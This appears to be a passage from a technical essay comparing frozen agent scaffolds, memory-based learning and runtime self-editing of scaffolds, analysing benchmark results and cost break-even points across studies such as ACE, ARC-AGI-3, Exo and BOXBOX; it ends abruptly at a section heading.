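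Developers can handle differences they know about before release with several frozen scaffolds and a way to choose between them. Only information that was missing before release gives a reason to let something change afterwards, and even then saving it to the agent's memory may be enough. Studies of adaptive agents often report one overall gain, which can combine the effects of choosing a better scaffold, remembering new information and editing the scaffold.

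### What one scaffold for everything can cost

Suppose a developer has a fixed list of candidate scaffolds and deploys one of them for every task. Compared with using the best candidate on each task, the most this can cost is

E[max_h V(h, x)] − max_h E[V(h, x)],

where both averages run over the tasks x that arrive. The first term is the average success of someone who always picks the right scaffold, and the second is the average success of the best single one. Researchers who study algorithm selection, the problem of choosing which of several programs to run on a given input, measure the same gap. They call the ideal chooser the virtual best solver and the best single program the single best solver, and they judge a real selector by how much of the gap it closes.

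Take two equally common types of task. Scaffold A solves 80% of one type and 40% of the other, scaffold B does the reverse, and scaffold C solves 65% of both. C is the best single choice, because A and B average only 60%. A perfect chooser would score 80%, so using C everywhere costs 15 points. Now add a router, a piece of frozen code that looks at each new task and picks A or B. If it picks correctly 90% of the time, it scores

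0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76,

which recovers 11 of the 15 points without any editing at runtime. Even a mediocre router would help, since it beats C as soon as it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

The last four points depend on information that the router doesn't have when the task arrives. Let s stand for what it can see at that moment, such as the request and the file names, and let R = E[max_h E[V(h, x) | s]] be the best score that any choice based on s can reach. The loss then splits into two parts:

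(R − max_h E[V(h, x)]) + (E[max_h V(h, x)] − R).

In the example, these are 11 and 4 points. A developer can recover the 11 points in advance. The other 4 require learning something during the task, but not necessarily editing the scaffold. A frozen control loop could start with A, detect after a few steps that the task is of the other type, and switch to B.

The formula is misleading if h ranges over every possible program, because some scaffold then already contains the answer to each task, and the "loss" only measures how far the best single scaffold is from perfect. V also has to be the true chance of success, because taking the best of several single runs on each task would count luck as part of the loss.

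### A separate workflow for every question

*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large that element of luck can be. A workflow here is the part of a scaffold that decides which model calls run, in what order and with what prompts. The paper compares AFlow, which searches for a single workflow to use on a whole benchmark, with ScoreFlow, which trains a generator to write a new workflow for each question. The researchers also ran AFlow's best workflow five times, and its five best workflows once each. In both of these sets of runs, they counted a question as covered if any of the five answers was right.

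| Benchmark | AFlow's best workflow | ScoreFlow, one workflow per question | Covered by five runs of the best workflow | Covered by five different workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.30% | 91.48% | 92.45% | 93.87% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 99.24% | 98.91% | 99.24% | 100.00% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.58% | 97.79% | 96.87% | 97.35% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 82.92% | 84.35% | 83.39% | 87.04% |

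Writing a workflow for every question gained less than one point on average. The last two columns assume a perfect way of recognising the right answer among five, so no one achieved those scores. In those columns, five different workflows covered about 1.6 points more than five runs of the same one, and 3.65 points more on MATH. This difference roughly measures how much a good router could gain by choosing among these workflows, after allowing for luck.

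The researchers conclude that per-question workflows are not always necessary, which is fair for these benchmarks. The questions are short and contain everything the model needs, so all the important information is available before the work begins. Agents in unfamiliar software or on unfamiliar websites have more to discover.

### The same lessons, learned before or during deployment

To find out what deployment adds, researchers can run one learning method twice, once on training tasks before release and once on the test tasks as they arrive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, did this with ACE, the hand-designed method that Meta-Harness later beat on text classification. (They are a different group from those behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and Self-Harness.)

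ACE builds a playbook, a list of short lessons that the model reads before each task. After an attempt, the same model reviews the record, extracts lessons from what worked and what failed, and writes them as numbered entries with counters for how often each one helped or misled. Ordinary code, not the model, merges the new entries into the list and removes near-duplicates. This procedure never changes, so the agent is learning through memory under a frozen scaffold, although many of the lessons work as standing instructions, which puts them on the border between memory and scaffold.

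In the "before" condition, ACE went through the training tasks up to five times, and the researchers then tested the playbook without changing it further. In the "during" condition, the agent attempted each test task with its current playbook and updated the playbook afterwards. The reviewing step had access to the correct answers in only some runs. All runs used DeepSeek-V3.1.

| How the playbook was learned | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
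|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Before the test, with answers | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Before the test, without answers | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| During the test, with answers | not reported | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| During the test, without answers | 56.1% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Before and then during, without answers | 59.5% | not reported | not reported |

Learning in advance did better than learning during the test on both finance benchmarks, with or without answers. On AppWorld the two were almost level. The paper's main results list 59.5% for learning during the test, but that agent started with a playbook learned beforehand. Without that playbook at the start, it scored 56.1%.

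Some of the advantage of learning in advance comes from extra practice. An agent that learns during the test starts with an empty playbook and sees each task once. When ACE made only one pass through AppWorld's training tasks, with answers, the agent scored 56.8% with the resulting fixed playbook, hardly better than when it learned during the test without answers.

The AppWorld average also combines two opposite results. On the ordinary test tasks, the agent finished 75.0% with a playbook learned in advance without answers and 67.9% with one learned during the test. On the harder set, it finished 54.4% with the fixed playbook and 61.4% when it learned during the test. An agent that did both finished 69.6% of the ordinary tasks and 66.0% of the harder ones. If these differences are not due to chance, learning in deployment helped where preparation had worked badly and did some harm where it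 had worked well. This may be because the harder tasks resemble the training tasks less. AppWorld's tasks also come in groups of similar tasks, so an agent that learns during the test can use what it learned on one task for the next in the group.

The finance results show that learning during deployment can make an agent worse when the tasks come without useful feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can learn from whether its code runs or fails, even without the correct answer. In FiNER, it labels figures in financial filings with one of 139 types and gets no similar sign that a label is wrong. When it learned during the test without the correct answers, it scored 3.4 points lower than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook.

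How the scaffold manages its memory matters as much as when the agent learns. An older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. In one AppWorld run, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than with no memory. ACE avoids this by letting the model add or change entries but not rewrite the whole list. A developer can build in this restriction before release.

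*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many possible ways to learn and searches for better ones. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. A developer could freeze the best procedure found, as with Meta-Harness's example memory.

### When the websites become less familiar

An older experiment varied how much the test differed from the training tasks. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, gave a web agent a memory of reusable routines. From a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, for example, the agent would save the steps for finding any product there, with a blank for the product name. In one condition, the agent extracted routines from human-annotated training examples before the test. In the other, it extracted them during the test from its own attempts, using only those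 that a model judged successful.

The benchmark, Mind2Web, counts a step as correct if the agent chose the right element on the page and the right action. With GPT-4, the shares of correct steps were as follows.

| Test tasks | Earlier agent without routines | Routines learned before | Routines learned during |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar websites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| New websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
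| New subject areas | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

Learning before deployment scored 1.5 points higher on familiar websites, while learning during deployment scored 2.9 points higher in new subject areas. The second result makes sense because the training examples on some sites were about shopping and the test tasks were about something else, such as applying for a job at Amazon. Routines learned from the test tasks were bound to fit better.

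Yet even in new subject areas, routines learned in advance provided 14.0 of the 16.9 points gained, even though the researchers picked them at random from all subject areas instead of looking for relevant ones. A rule fixed before deployment that retrieved the most relevant routines might have provided some of the remaining 2.9 points. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) compares a more structured memory with these step-by-step routines and reports that the structured memory has distinct advantages on unseen websites.

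As in AppWorld, the less the developer's tasks resemble the real ones, the more there is to gain from learning after release. In both studies, memory was enough to obtain that gain. The results are now mainly of historical interest, though, because the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks in every condition and current models are far more capable.

### Games with hidden rules

The clearest gains from letting an agent edit more than its memory come from games. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues found no benefit on Terminal-Bench, then turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and people can solve all of them.

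The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a person needs a_human actions to finish a level and the agent needs a_agent, the level earns

min(1.15, (a_human / a_agent)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and thinking or inspecting the screen doesn't lower the score. Each run could use up to 2,000 actions.

The experiment used VISTA, a hand-built scaffold for visual games. VISTA gives the agent the original images and tools for inspecting them. It also has two memory files, a guide to the game that lasts across levels and a scratchpad that it clears after each level. The researchers ran VISTA with both files off, with both on, and in a version where the agent could also write its own tools, procedures and hooks, which are rules that run automatically when a specific event occurs. They chose two models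 that could make progress on the games but had not mastered them.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Levels finished per game | GPT-5.6 Terra: score | Levels finished per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| VISTA, fixed, no memory files | 43.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| VISTA with memory | 59.3 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with memory and full editing | 77.5 | 6.2 | 38.2 | 4.8 |

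The 25 games have 7.3 levels on average. For Opus, memory added 16.0 points and full editing another 18.2; for GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding gains were 4.8 and 12.3. These large gains came on top of a scaffold that was already well designed.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, memory raised the average number of levels finished from 3.5 to 4.6, and full editing raised it only to 4.8, so much of full editing's extra score came from finishing levels in fewer actions. Two games, m0r0 and tr87, accounted for more than 60% of the gain over memory alone. On m0r0, the fixed scaffold scored 71.8 and the scaffold with memory scored 8.8. When scores vary that much, one run per game is not enough to measure the gain precisely. The Opus result is more convincing because full editing beat memory on 15 games, tied on four and lost on six.

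### What the agents built

In tr87, the player has to match symbols. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the small symbols, started trying combinations one by one, and filled its guide with lists of those that had failed. After 1,415 actions it had finished one level of six. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that extracted each symbol exactly from the grid, and on the second level it wrote another that compared symbols after every rotation and reflection. It finished all six levels in 256 actions. Notes cannot correct a misreading the way a program can, because they contain only what the model believes it saw.

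In lp85, the player rotates rings of tiles until marked ones reach their targets. With memory alone, Opus finished the game in 271 actions, fewer than the human baseline of 388. With full editing, it wrote one program to read the board and another to search for a short sequence of rotations, and it finished in 104 actions. Most of the reduction came on the last level, which took 20 actions instead of 133.

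In ls20, a maze with moving objects, Opus wrote route planners that predicted where an object would be when the player arrived. It won in 666 actions, compared with 776 for people. The researchers describe this as the only complete win on that game, but their table shows that the memory-only agent also finished all seven levels, with a lower efficiency score.

Tools accounted for most of the editing. Opus wrote about 11 per game and GPT-5.6 Terra about 20, and each tool ran about ten times on average. The agents almost never wrote hooks. Once they could write tools, Opus used its memory files 17% less and GPT-5.6 Terra used its files 24% less.

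Some of these tools depend on rules that the agent could learn only by playing, such as the rule that tr87's symbols match under rotation. Others, such as a program that shows what changed between two screens or one that finds connected shapes, would be useful in many grid games, so a developer who had studied a few other games could have supplied them in advance.

### The missing comparison

The experiment did not include a scaffold that a developer had built using some games, frozen, and then tested on others. This omission is understandable, since Wang and colleagues wanted the best result on each game, not a scaffold that transfers. But without that comparison, the 18.2 points Opus gained over memory are an upper estimate of the gain that depended on discoveries made while playing. For example, if a frozen set of general grid tools had raised the score from 59.3 to 72, runtime editing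 would have added only 5.5 more points.

A frozen scaffold might also have let the agent write and run temporary scripts, as Live-SWE-agent did when it wrote a reader for library records. The experiment first gave the agent memory, then added tools, procedures and hooks together, so it can't separate the benefit of letting the agent run its own code from the benefit of letting it change the scaffold.

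A better model may also remove an apparent need for scaffold edits. According to Wang and colleagues, VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with the later Claude Opus 5.0. VISTA in its original form lets the agent edit its memory but not write tools. On these games, then, the stronger model with memory editing alone did better than Opus 4.8 with full editing, though new games may prove harder.

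*KPHarness* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study in Minecraft, comes closer to the missing test. It uses a fixed model that turns images and instructions into game actions. When the agent gets stuck, its scaffold runs a small experiment, such as checking whether a target is out of reach or just out of view, and then picks a remedy. Between attempts, a second model proposes changes to the scaffold, and the system keeps a change only if it improves the score in a paired test. The researchers then froze everything and tried 60 new tasks. The agent solved 15, compared with 8 for the model without the scaffold.

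A simpler version, which collected remedies but did not learn which experiments to run, solved only 7 of the new tasks. On the 149 tasks of the main evaluation, most of which it had practised on, it had raised the number solved from 39 to 63. Knowing how to find out what went wrong may therefore have carried over better than a stock of remedies, though the numbers are small. The frozen scaffold could still run its experiments and so collect facts about each new task. The study did not include an agent that kept editing during those 60 tasks, so it shows that a frozen scaffold can help in unfamiliar games but not how much continued editing would have added.

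### Smaller gains on longer games

Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on five games from EdgeBench, including the dungeon adventure NetHack and simulations of a theme park and a transport company. The agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays the game, and it could submit the program for scoring along the way and use the feedback. In the editing condition, the system paused the agent after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first, so that another copy of the model could read a summary of the agent's work and revise the scaffold. These pauses counted towards the 12 hours.

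Editing raised the average score over two runs from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Most of the gain came from NetHack for Opus (44.3 to 61.3) and from the theme park game for GPT-5.4 (36.2 to 50.0). Editing had no effect or slightly lowered the score on one of the five games for Opus and on two for GPT-5.4.

The editing model mainly changed the agent's memory. It diagnosed failures, pointed out details the agent had missed and told it to stop repeating itself. A frozen scaffold that called a reviewer every two hours and saved its advice could have done much the same. The experiment didn't test memory edits alone, so it doesn't show that any of the gain needed new tools or control code.

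The starting scaffolds may also explain why the gains were smaller. Claude Code and Codex already let an agent write and run programs, and the task itself was to write a program. The agent could therefore build a better way to analyse a game without changing its scaffold. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, permission to write tools gave the agent a new way to see and plan.

### The ceiling that fixed weights impose

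However good its information, an agent with a fixed model may reach a point where no scaffold helps. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out this idea formally. Let W be the fixed weights and V*(W) the highest quality the model can reach with any scaffold it can construct. If each round of revision adds an expected gain η_t to a starting quality V₀, then

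Σ_t η_t ≤ V*(W) − V₀.

The gains must eventually shrink towards zero because their total cannot exceed the remaining room for improvement. Applying this result to real agents requires assuming that rewriting a scaffold can widen the range of results the model can reach with the same weights, and that no such rewrite can pass a ceiling V*(W). Together, these assumptions imply that fixed weights limit an agent in the long run but do not keep its behaviour steady in the meantime.

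If the ceiling exists, it applies both to a search before release and to edits after release. An agent that edits itself can use better information to get closer to the ceiling, but not to pass it. But V*(W) covers only scaffolds the model itself could construct. A developer, or a stronger model working for the developer, may write one that the deployed model could not. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own scaffold but generally benefited from those edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore pass a weak model's ceiling before release, even though they know less about the task.

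The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the assumption that a scaffold can let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. On tr87, GPT-5.6 Terra went from one level to six when it could write tools. However, it might have reached six with memory alone after enough attempts, and the tools might only have made it faster. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. It would hold the model fixed and compare an agent without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them. Each agent would attempt the same tasks many times, to see whether those with better scaffolds solve tasks that the others never solve.

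The assumption of a ceiling is harder to test. A success rate can never exceed 100%, so the assumption matters only if V*(W) is lower than that, and nobody knows how to measure V*(W). A scaffold could also get around the ceiling by training the model on data the model wrote, a case the paper discusses, because the weights would then change. Calling a stronger model from within the scaffold would have a similar effect.

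The usual slowdown in an agent's progress also doesn't show that it is near a ceiling. In the paper's own test on 55 software issues, the average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for Claude Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 for Claude Haiku. But as the agents solved the easier issues, only harder ones remained. The amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next in 401 real programming sessions with AI, and it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed.

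Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches exactly the ceiling of the best single agent. This is consistent with the router example, where a perfect choice between A and B raised the average from 60 to 80, because a ceiling in the paper is the best result on any case and the example concerns an average over cases. A and B each reach 80 on the tasks that suit them, so a perfect choice between them has the same ceiling but a higher average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that developers should upgrade the model before combining agents. That may often be good advice, but the proof doesn't establish it when the goal is better average performance.

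### Three kinds of gain

How a gain is classified depends first on whether the developer could have known the relevant fact before release. If not, it also depends on whether the frozen scaffold lets the agent record the fact and act on it.

| Gain | What it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable in advance | A better frozen scaffold, or several with a router | Type checks for TypeScript; ACE's playbook for finance; general tools for reading a grid |
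| Obtainable with memory alone | A frozen rule for saving and loading what the agent learns | Routines for an unfamiliar website; the rules of a new game |
| Needing scaffold edits | A change to code or instructions that the agent cannot work around | A retry loop that always runs a forty-minute test suite; input code that keeps adding useless diagnostic output |

A gain can move up the table when the developer improves the frozen scaffold. For example, if the retry loop has a setting for which tests to run, and the agent can save that setting in memory, the agent no longer needs to edit the scaffold to handle the forty-minute test suite. A developer can add such a setting only after realising that someone will need it, so scaffold edits remain useful mainly for problems the developer did not foresee even in outline. How much those edits would add is still unknown, because none of these experiments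 compared runtime editing with a frozen scaffold that had good general tools, a working memory and permission to write scripts.

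## When does editing repay its cost?

A developer pays once to search for a good scaffold before deployment, but an agent that edits its own scaffold adds editing costs while it works. If a thousand customers each have such an agent, they may all pay for their agents to discover the same improvement.

Let C be the search bill, N the number of tasks that all the customers' agents handle, and c_F the cost of running the frozen scaffold on one task. For an agent that adapts separately, let L be what it spends on learning, n the number of tasks on which it uses what it learned, and c_E its running cost per task. The average costs per task are then

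C/N + c_F for the searched scaffold, and L/n + c_E for the self-editing agent.

Signing up more customers raises N but leaves n unchanged. A popular product can therefore justify an expensive search before deployment, while editing during the run makes the most sense for a single agent with a long, repetitive job.

### Where the two bills meet

Live-SWE-agent makes new tools for every bug, so its learning cost recurs with each issue. In tests by Xia and colleagues with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this added an average of $0.12 per issue. If a developer instead pays $22,000 for one Darwin Gödel Machine search and gets a frozen agent that costs the same to run as mini-SWE-agent, making tools for each bug is cheaper up to about 183,000 issues ($22,000 ÷ $0.12).

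The calculation assumes that both agents fix the same share of bugs, which nobody has shown. If a fixed bug is worth more than $12, an advantage of one percentage point is worth more than $0.12 per issue. Most companies would value a fixed bug at far more than $12, so a small difference in the share of bugs fixed would outweigh the difference in running cost. The assumption about running costs also favors the search, since *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that its better agents cost more to run than the one it started from.

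The break-even point also depends heavily on prices. With Gemini 3 Pro, making tools added $0.02 per issue, which moves the break-even point to 1.1 million issues. With GPT-5, making tools saved $0.01 per issue, so on cost alone the search would never recover its cost. But $22,000 is an old price for a search. The SelfSearch run whose agent tied with Codex cost $4.03, which a developer saving $0.12 per issue would recover after 34 issues.

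### When automated design has paid for itself

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked when a search beats the agents that people have already designed. Their searches ran for 30 rounds on each of four question-answering datasets, with GPT-4o designing agents that ran on GPT-3.5. They compared the cost per correct answer. If a designed agent costs c₁ per question and is right with probability p₁, and the best hand-made agent has cost c₀ and probability p₀, the search pays for itself after

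N* = C / (p₁c₀/p₀ − c₁)

questions. If the bottom line is zero or negative, it never does.

On DROP and MMLU, the search broke even after about 15,000 questions, but only in a version that ignored its own earlier designs. On the other two datasets, it never broke even, because the designed agents cost more to run than the hand-made ones and their extra correct answers did not make up for it. This calculation counts only the computing cost of a wrong answer, which is reasonable when a reliable check can catch the error and less so otherwise.

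Those models are now very old, and searches have become much cheaper. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gave off-the-shelf coding agents $5, $10 or $25 to improve an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, then froze the result. Without special guidance, the coding agents beat the published skill-optimisation methods on all five benchmarks. On spreadsheet tasks, for example, average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 69.4%. Spending more hardly helped, since the $25 runs averaged only 0.03 higher than the $5 runs on a scale from 0 to 1.

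On three of the five benchmarks, however, the improved agent cost more to run than the original, so only better answers could justify the cost of the search. But on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, almost every search replaced the model with an ordinary program and cut the running cost to nearly zero. That makes the search well worth its cost if all future chores resemble the benchmark's, but as Tsui and colleagues acknowledge, the replacement doesn't make the agent better in general.

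A good scaffold can also save money by making a cheaper model usable. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for scaffolds for three small models on seven routine business tasks. The best small model averaged 80.2% at $0.07 per run with its new scaffolds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.7% at $1.74 with a generic one. They calculate that a $20 search pays for itself after 13 runs on average. But they ran each search three times and kept the best result, so the cost was closer to $60 and the break-even point closer to 39 runs. That is still very few, though the comparison accepts lower accuracy. The searches also worked less well on varied work, with accuracy falling from 89.1% to 68.0% when the researchers mixed more workflows into two of the tasks.

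Cost estimates should also include failed searches. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write robot skills in simulation and froze those that passed an exam. Most of the seven finished skills cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each, but including the 13 attempts that produced nothing raises the cost to $55 per skill. The three skills they retested succeeded in 148 of 150 new episodes with no model running.

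Most of the cost of a search comes from trying candidates, so recent methods aim to choose them better. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reached 67.7% on its development tasks after 391 trial runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400. *MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used past scores to predict which combination of scaffold parts to try next. With the same number of candidates as Meta-Harness, it scored 2 to 7 points higher on four kinds of task and cut the total cost of searching and testing by 14.6%.

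### How Exo's agent edits itself

The best evidence for the benefits of editing comes from Exo, which Krentsel and colleagues built to let an agent learn while it works. Exo divides the scaffold into two parts. The editable part starts at about 1,000 lines of code and contains the prompts, tools and memory rules, along with the code that builds each model input. It also contains the agent's procedure for deciding when to attempt an improvement, so the agent can change that too.

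The protected part, about 20,000 lines, keeps a history of every message, tool call and scaffold change. The agent can read and add to this history but cannot erase it. The protected part also stores credentials, keeps earlier versions of the agent's files and controls access to its sandbox.

After editing its source files, the agent uses a separate program, the guardian, to activate the new version. The guardian builds the code and switches to it only if it passes a check. By default, the only check is that the build succeeds. If the check fails, the old version keeps running. After a successful switch, the agent continues the same task with its history intact.

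The history also records the cost of each model call and how much of its input was cached, meaning the provider had processed that text recently and charged less for it. The agent can therefore look for wasted spending even when nobody grades its work.

### Early spending in a long game

Krentsel and colleagues first tried Exo in a game based on RuneScape, an online world where players fight monsters, gather materials and trade. They compared it with Codex and with Pi, another agent scaffold, using GPT-6.1 Sol for all three. One objective was to train every combat skill to its maximum, which takes hours.

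After ten minutes, Exo had spent about $0.31, compared with $0.12 for Codex and $0.16 for Pi. Exo spent much of the extra money on a tool that carried out a batch of attacks in one call. When attacks kept failing, the agent revised the tool to skip targets it couldn't reach and to retreat sooner. It later wrote another tool that picked the weakest skill, trained it for three minutes, collected nearby items and stopped if the character's health ran low. Each call to these tools replaced a series of model decisions.

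Pi's total spending overtook Exo's after 25 minutes, and Codex's did after 86. These times don't account for how far each agent had progressed, so the final costs are a better guide. Exo finished the objective for $3.71, compared with $7.26 for Codex and $7.95 for Pi. It was also cheapest at crafting a difficult piece of armour, at $2.99, compared with $3.90 for Codex and $3.41 for Pi.

The agents then repeated the combat objective on new accounts, each keeping its memory and files from the first run. Exo made no more changes to its scaffold and finished for $1.92. Codex spent $6.87 and Pi $10.89.

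Quests gave the opposite result. Each quest happens once and needs mostly different steps, items and places, so a tool built for one is seldom useful for the next. Over three runs, Exo spent an average of $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. Exo built reusable tools for talking to characters, but n in the formula was too small for the savings to cover the tools' cost.

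The combat and crafting results come from one run per agent. Codex and Pi also differ from Exo in many ways besides editing, so the game results can't show how much of the saving came from the edits.

### The same agent without editing

Three other experiments have the right control, which is an agent that has Exo's starting scaffold, memory and ordinary coding tools but cannot edit the scaffold. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol.

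On AppWorld, the agents worked through 50 tasks, with a grade and a chance to reflect after each. They then attempted 100 held-out variants of the same scenarios without grades or reflection. On SREGym, which tests how well agents diagnose faults in running software services, they learned from 21 incidents and then faced 20 new ones, which involved the same families of fault in different applications. The third experiment used 19 coding issues from Continual Learning Bench in a fixed order, with no held-out phase.

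| Measure | Without editing | With editing |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: held-out tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| AppWorld: cost per held-out task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| AppWorld: time per held-out task | 36.5 s | 31.9 s |
| SREGym: cost per held-out incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| SREGym: median diagnosis time | 81 s | 53 s |
| Coding: issues resolved | 100% | 100% |
| Coding: cost per issue, including reflection | $0.507 | $0.436 |

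On AppWorld, the total cost including learning was $57.36 for the control and $32.70 for Exo. Subtracting the cost of the held-out tasks leaves about $21.50 for the control's learning phase and $18.60 for Exo's, so on average the edits had paid for themselves before the held-out tasks began. In one of the three runs, Exo's running total dropped below the control's at the ninth task.

The gains were in cost and time. Correctness was the same on AppWorld and the coding issues and comparable on SREGym, but an agent that already passes 96.9% or 100% of its tasks has almost no room to improve. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses business tasks with plenty of room to improve, governed by invented company rules that no model could know in advance. After agents wrote down skills learned from five training tasks, they scored up to 16.44 points higher on five new tasks that combined the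 same rules differently. Learning can therefore raise correctness when an agent lacks a fact it needs, though these agents needed only written skills, not changes to their control code.

Editing also made little difference for a weaker model. With GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, Exo passed 59% of tasks for $6.63 in total, and the control passed 55% for $6.73. The agent made few edits and never reused its new tools on the held-out tasks. *AgentStream* (2026) found that the return depends heavily on the model even for methods that learn mainly through memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one method, ReasoningBank, cut costs to 64% of the baseline and improved results by 2.3%. With GPT-5.4, the only method that improved results cost 577% of the baseline.

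### How much could have been learned before release?

Part of Exo's saving on AppWorld came from correcting a fault that a developer could have fixed in advance. Cost per task fell by 61%, but the number of model calls fell by only 27%, so the average call also became much cheaper. The share of input read from the cache rose from 57.5% to 86.1%. One edit that contributed to this increase moved a changing task list out of the standing prompt. Caches generally reuse text only up to the first difference, so a change to a list near the top of the prompt makes everything after it more expensive. A developer who knew this could have put the list elsewhere before the first task.

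Another useful edit, a tool that fetched the documentation for several apps in one call, required some experience with AppWorld but not with any particular customer. Like a search before release, the experiment used graded practice tasks followed by new tasks from the same source. A developer who had those 50 practice tasks could have run the learning phase, frozen the resulting scaffold and given it to every customer. The $18.60 would then be part of C, paid once, instead of an L paid again for every agent.

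The combat run on a new account supports the same conclusion, because the agent kept its savings without further editing. In both cases the value came from experience with the work, and once the agent had that experience, it no longer needed permission to edit. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) shows how quickly advance preparation can pay for itself even without scaffold edits. On AppWorld, collecting 147 demonstrations from a strong model cost $86.73 and let a cheaper system save $0.42 per task, which recovered the cost after about 207 tasks.

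Developers can search for a scaffold before deployment only if they can get suitable practice tasks. A vendor may not have access to a company's own services and incidents, and Exo's SREGym tool, which gathers the signs of trouble its agent usually needs, would probably be less useful if the vendor had practised on the wrong kinds of fault. Krentsel and colleagues did not test a frozen scaffold found by searching on the same tasks, so their results don't show which approach would have been cheaper.

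### Search and editing compared on four-hour tasks

*BOXBOX* includes that kind of comparison, although its search used different tasks from the test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna had four hours to make a real software project run faster. Each approach started from the same simple scaffold, and the researchers ran each one three times on 50 test tasks.

| Approach | Speed relative to the original | Model cost per run |
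|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, frozen | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Scaffold from a search on other tasks, frozen | 1.28× | $24.56 |
| Outside controller edits the scaffold between attempts at the task | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| Agent calls for edits during the task | 1.70× | $16.43 |

The search bill adds at least $9.17 to each of the 150 test runs. More tasks would lower the cost per run, but the search would still not be worth it, because the scaffold it found was worse than the one it started from. Reviewing and revising the scaffold accounted for a median of 13.8% of the self-editing agent's model cost and 2.1% of its time, yet its total bill was lower than the frozen agent's. The frozen agent made little progress in its last two hours, going from 1.41× to 1.44×, while the self-editing agent went from 1.53× to 1.70×.

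This is the most direct evidence that editing can be worthwhile, and it applies to long tasks with a score available throughout. It is weaker evidence against search, because this search never found a consistent improvement even on its own training and validation tasks. A developer who saw those results would have ended the search and kept the starting scaffold.

Letting the agent decide when to edit also seems to save money. On 14 of the tasks, the researchers tried a version that reviewed the scaffold every 30 minutes, whether or not the agent asked. The average cost rose from $15.07 to $21.58 per run, and the speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.51×. The scheduled reviews could interrupt an experiment, and they used model calls even when they led to no changes.

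## Can an edit made in deployment be checked well enough?

The agents in BOXBOX could measure the speed of their software at any time, so they could quickly drop an edit that didn't help. Most deployed agents have no such measure. A coding agent might close 30 bug reports in a week and get no feedback on which fixes were right unless a user complains. Before a release, however, a developer can run each candidate scaffold on hundreds of tasks with known answers.

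Without known answers, an agent can confirm that a repaired tool now runs, but not that its finished work is correct more often. To confirm that, it needs correct answers and enough cases. Exo's default check tests only whether the code builds, so it provides neither.

### How much an edit has to gain

An edit that fixes some failures may also break tasks that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out how much fixing is enough. Let Z be the current scaffold's failure rate. Let L be the change in overall success that comes from tasks the scaffold now fails, and let d be the largest average change, up or down, that the developer allows on tasks it now gets right. Then

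overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)d.

The overall gain is L plus the change contributed by the tasks that worked. Those tasks make up a share 1 − Z of the total, and their average success rate falls by at most d. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the theorem splits such a task between the failed and working groups in proportion to its chance of failure.

With Z = 0.3 and d = 0.05, L must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent fails 300, and the edit could turn up to 35 of its 700 successes into failures. A net gain is certain only if the edit also turns more than 35 of the 300 failures, about 12%, into successes. A test that only repeats failed tasks, like the one in MOSS, can estimate L but not the losses among tasks the agent already completes.

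### The acceptance rule and its ceiling

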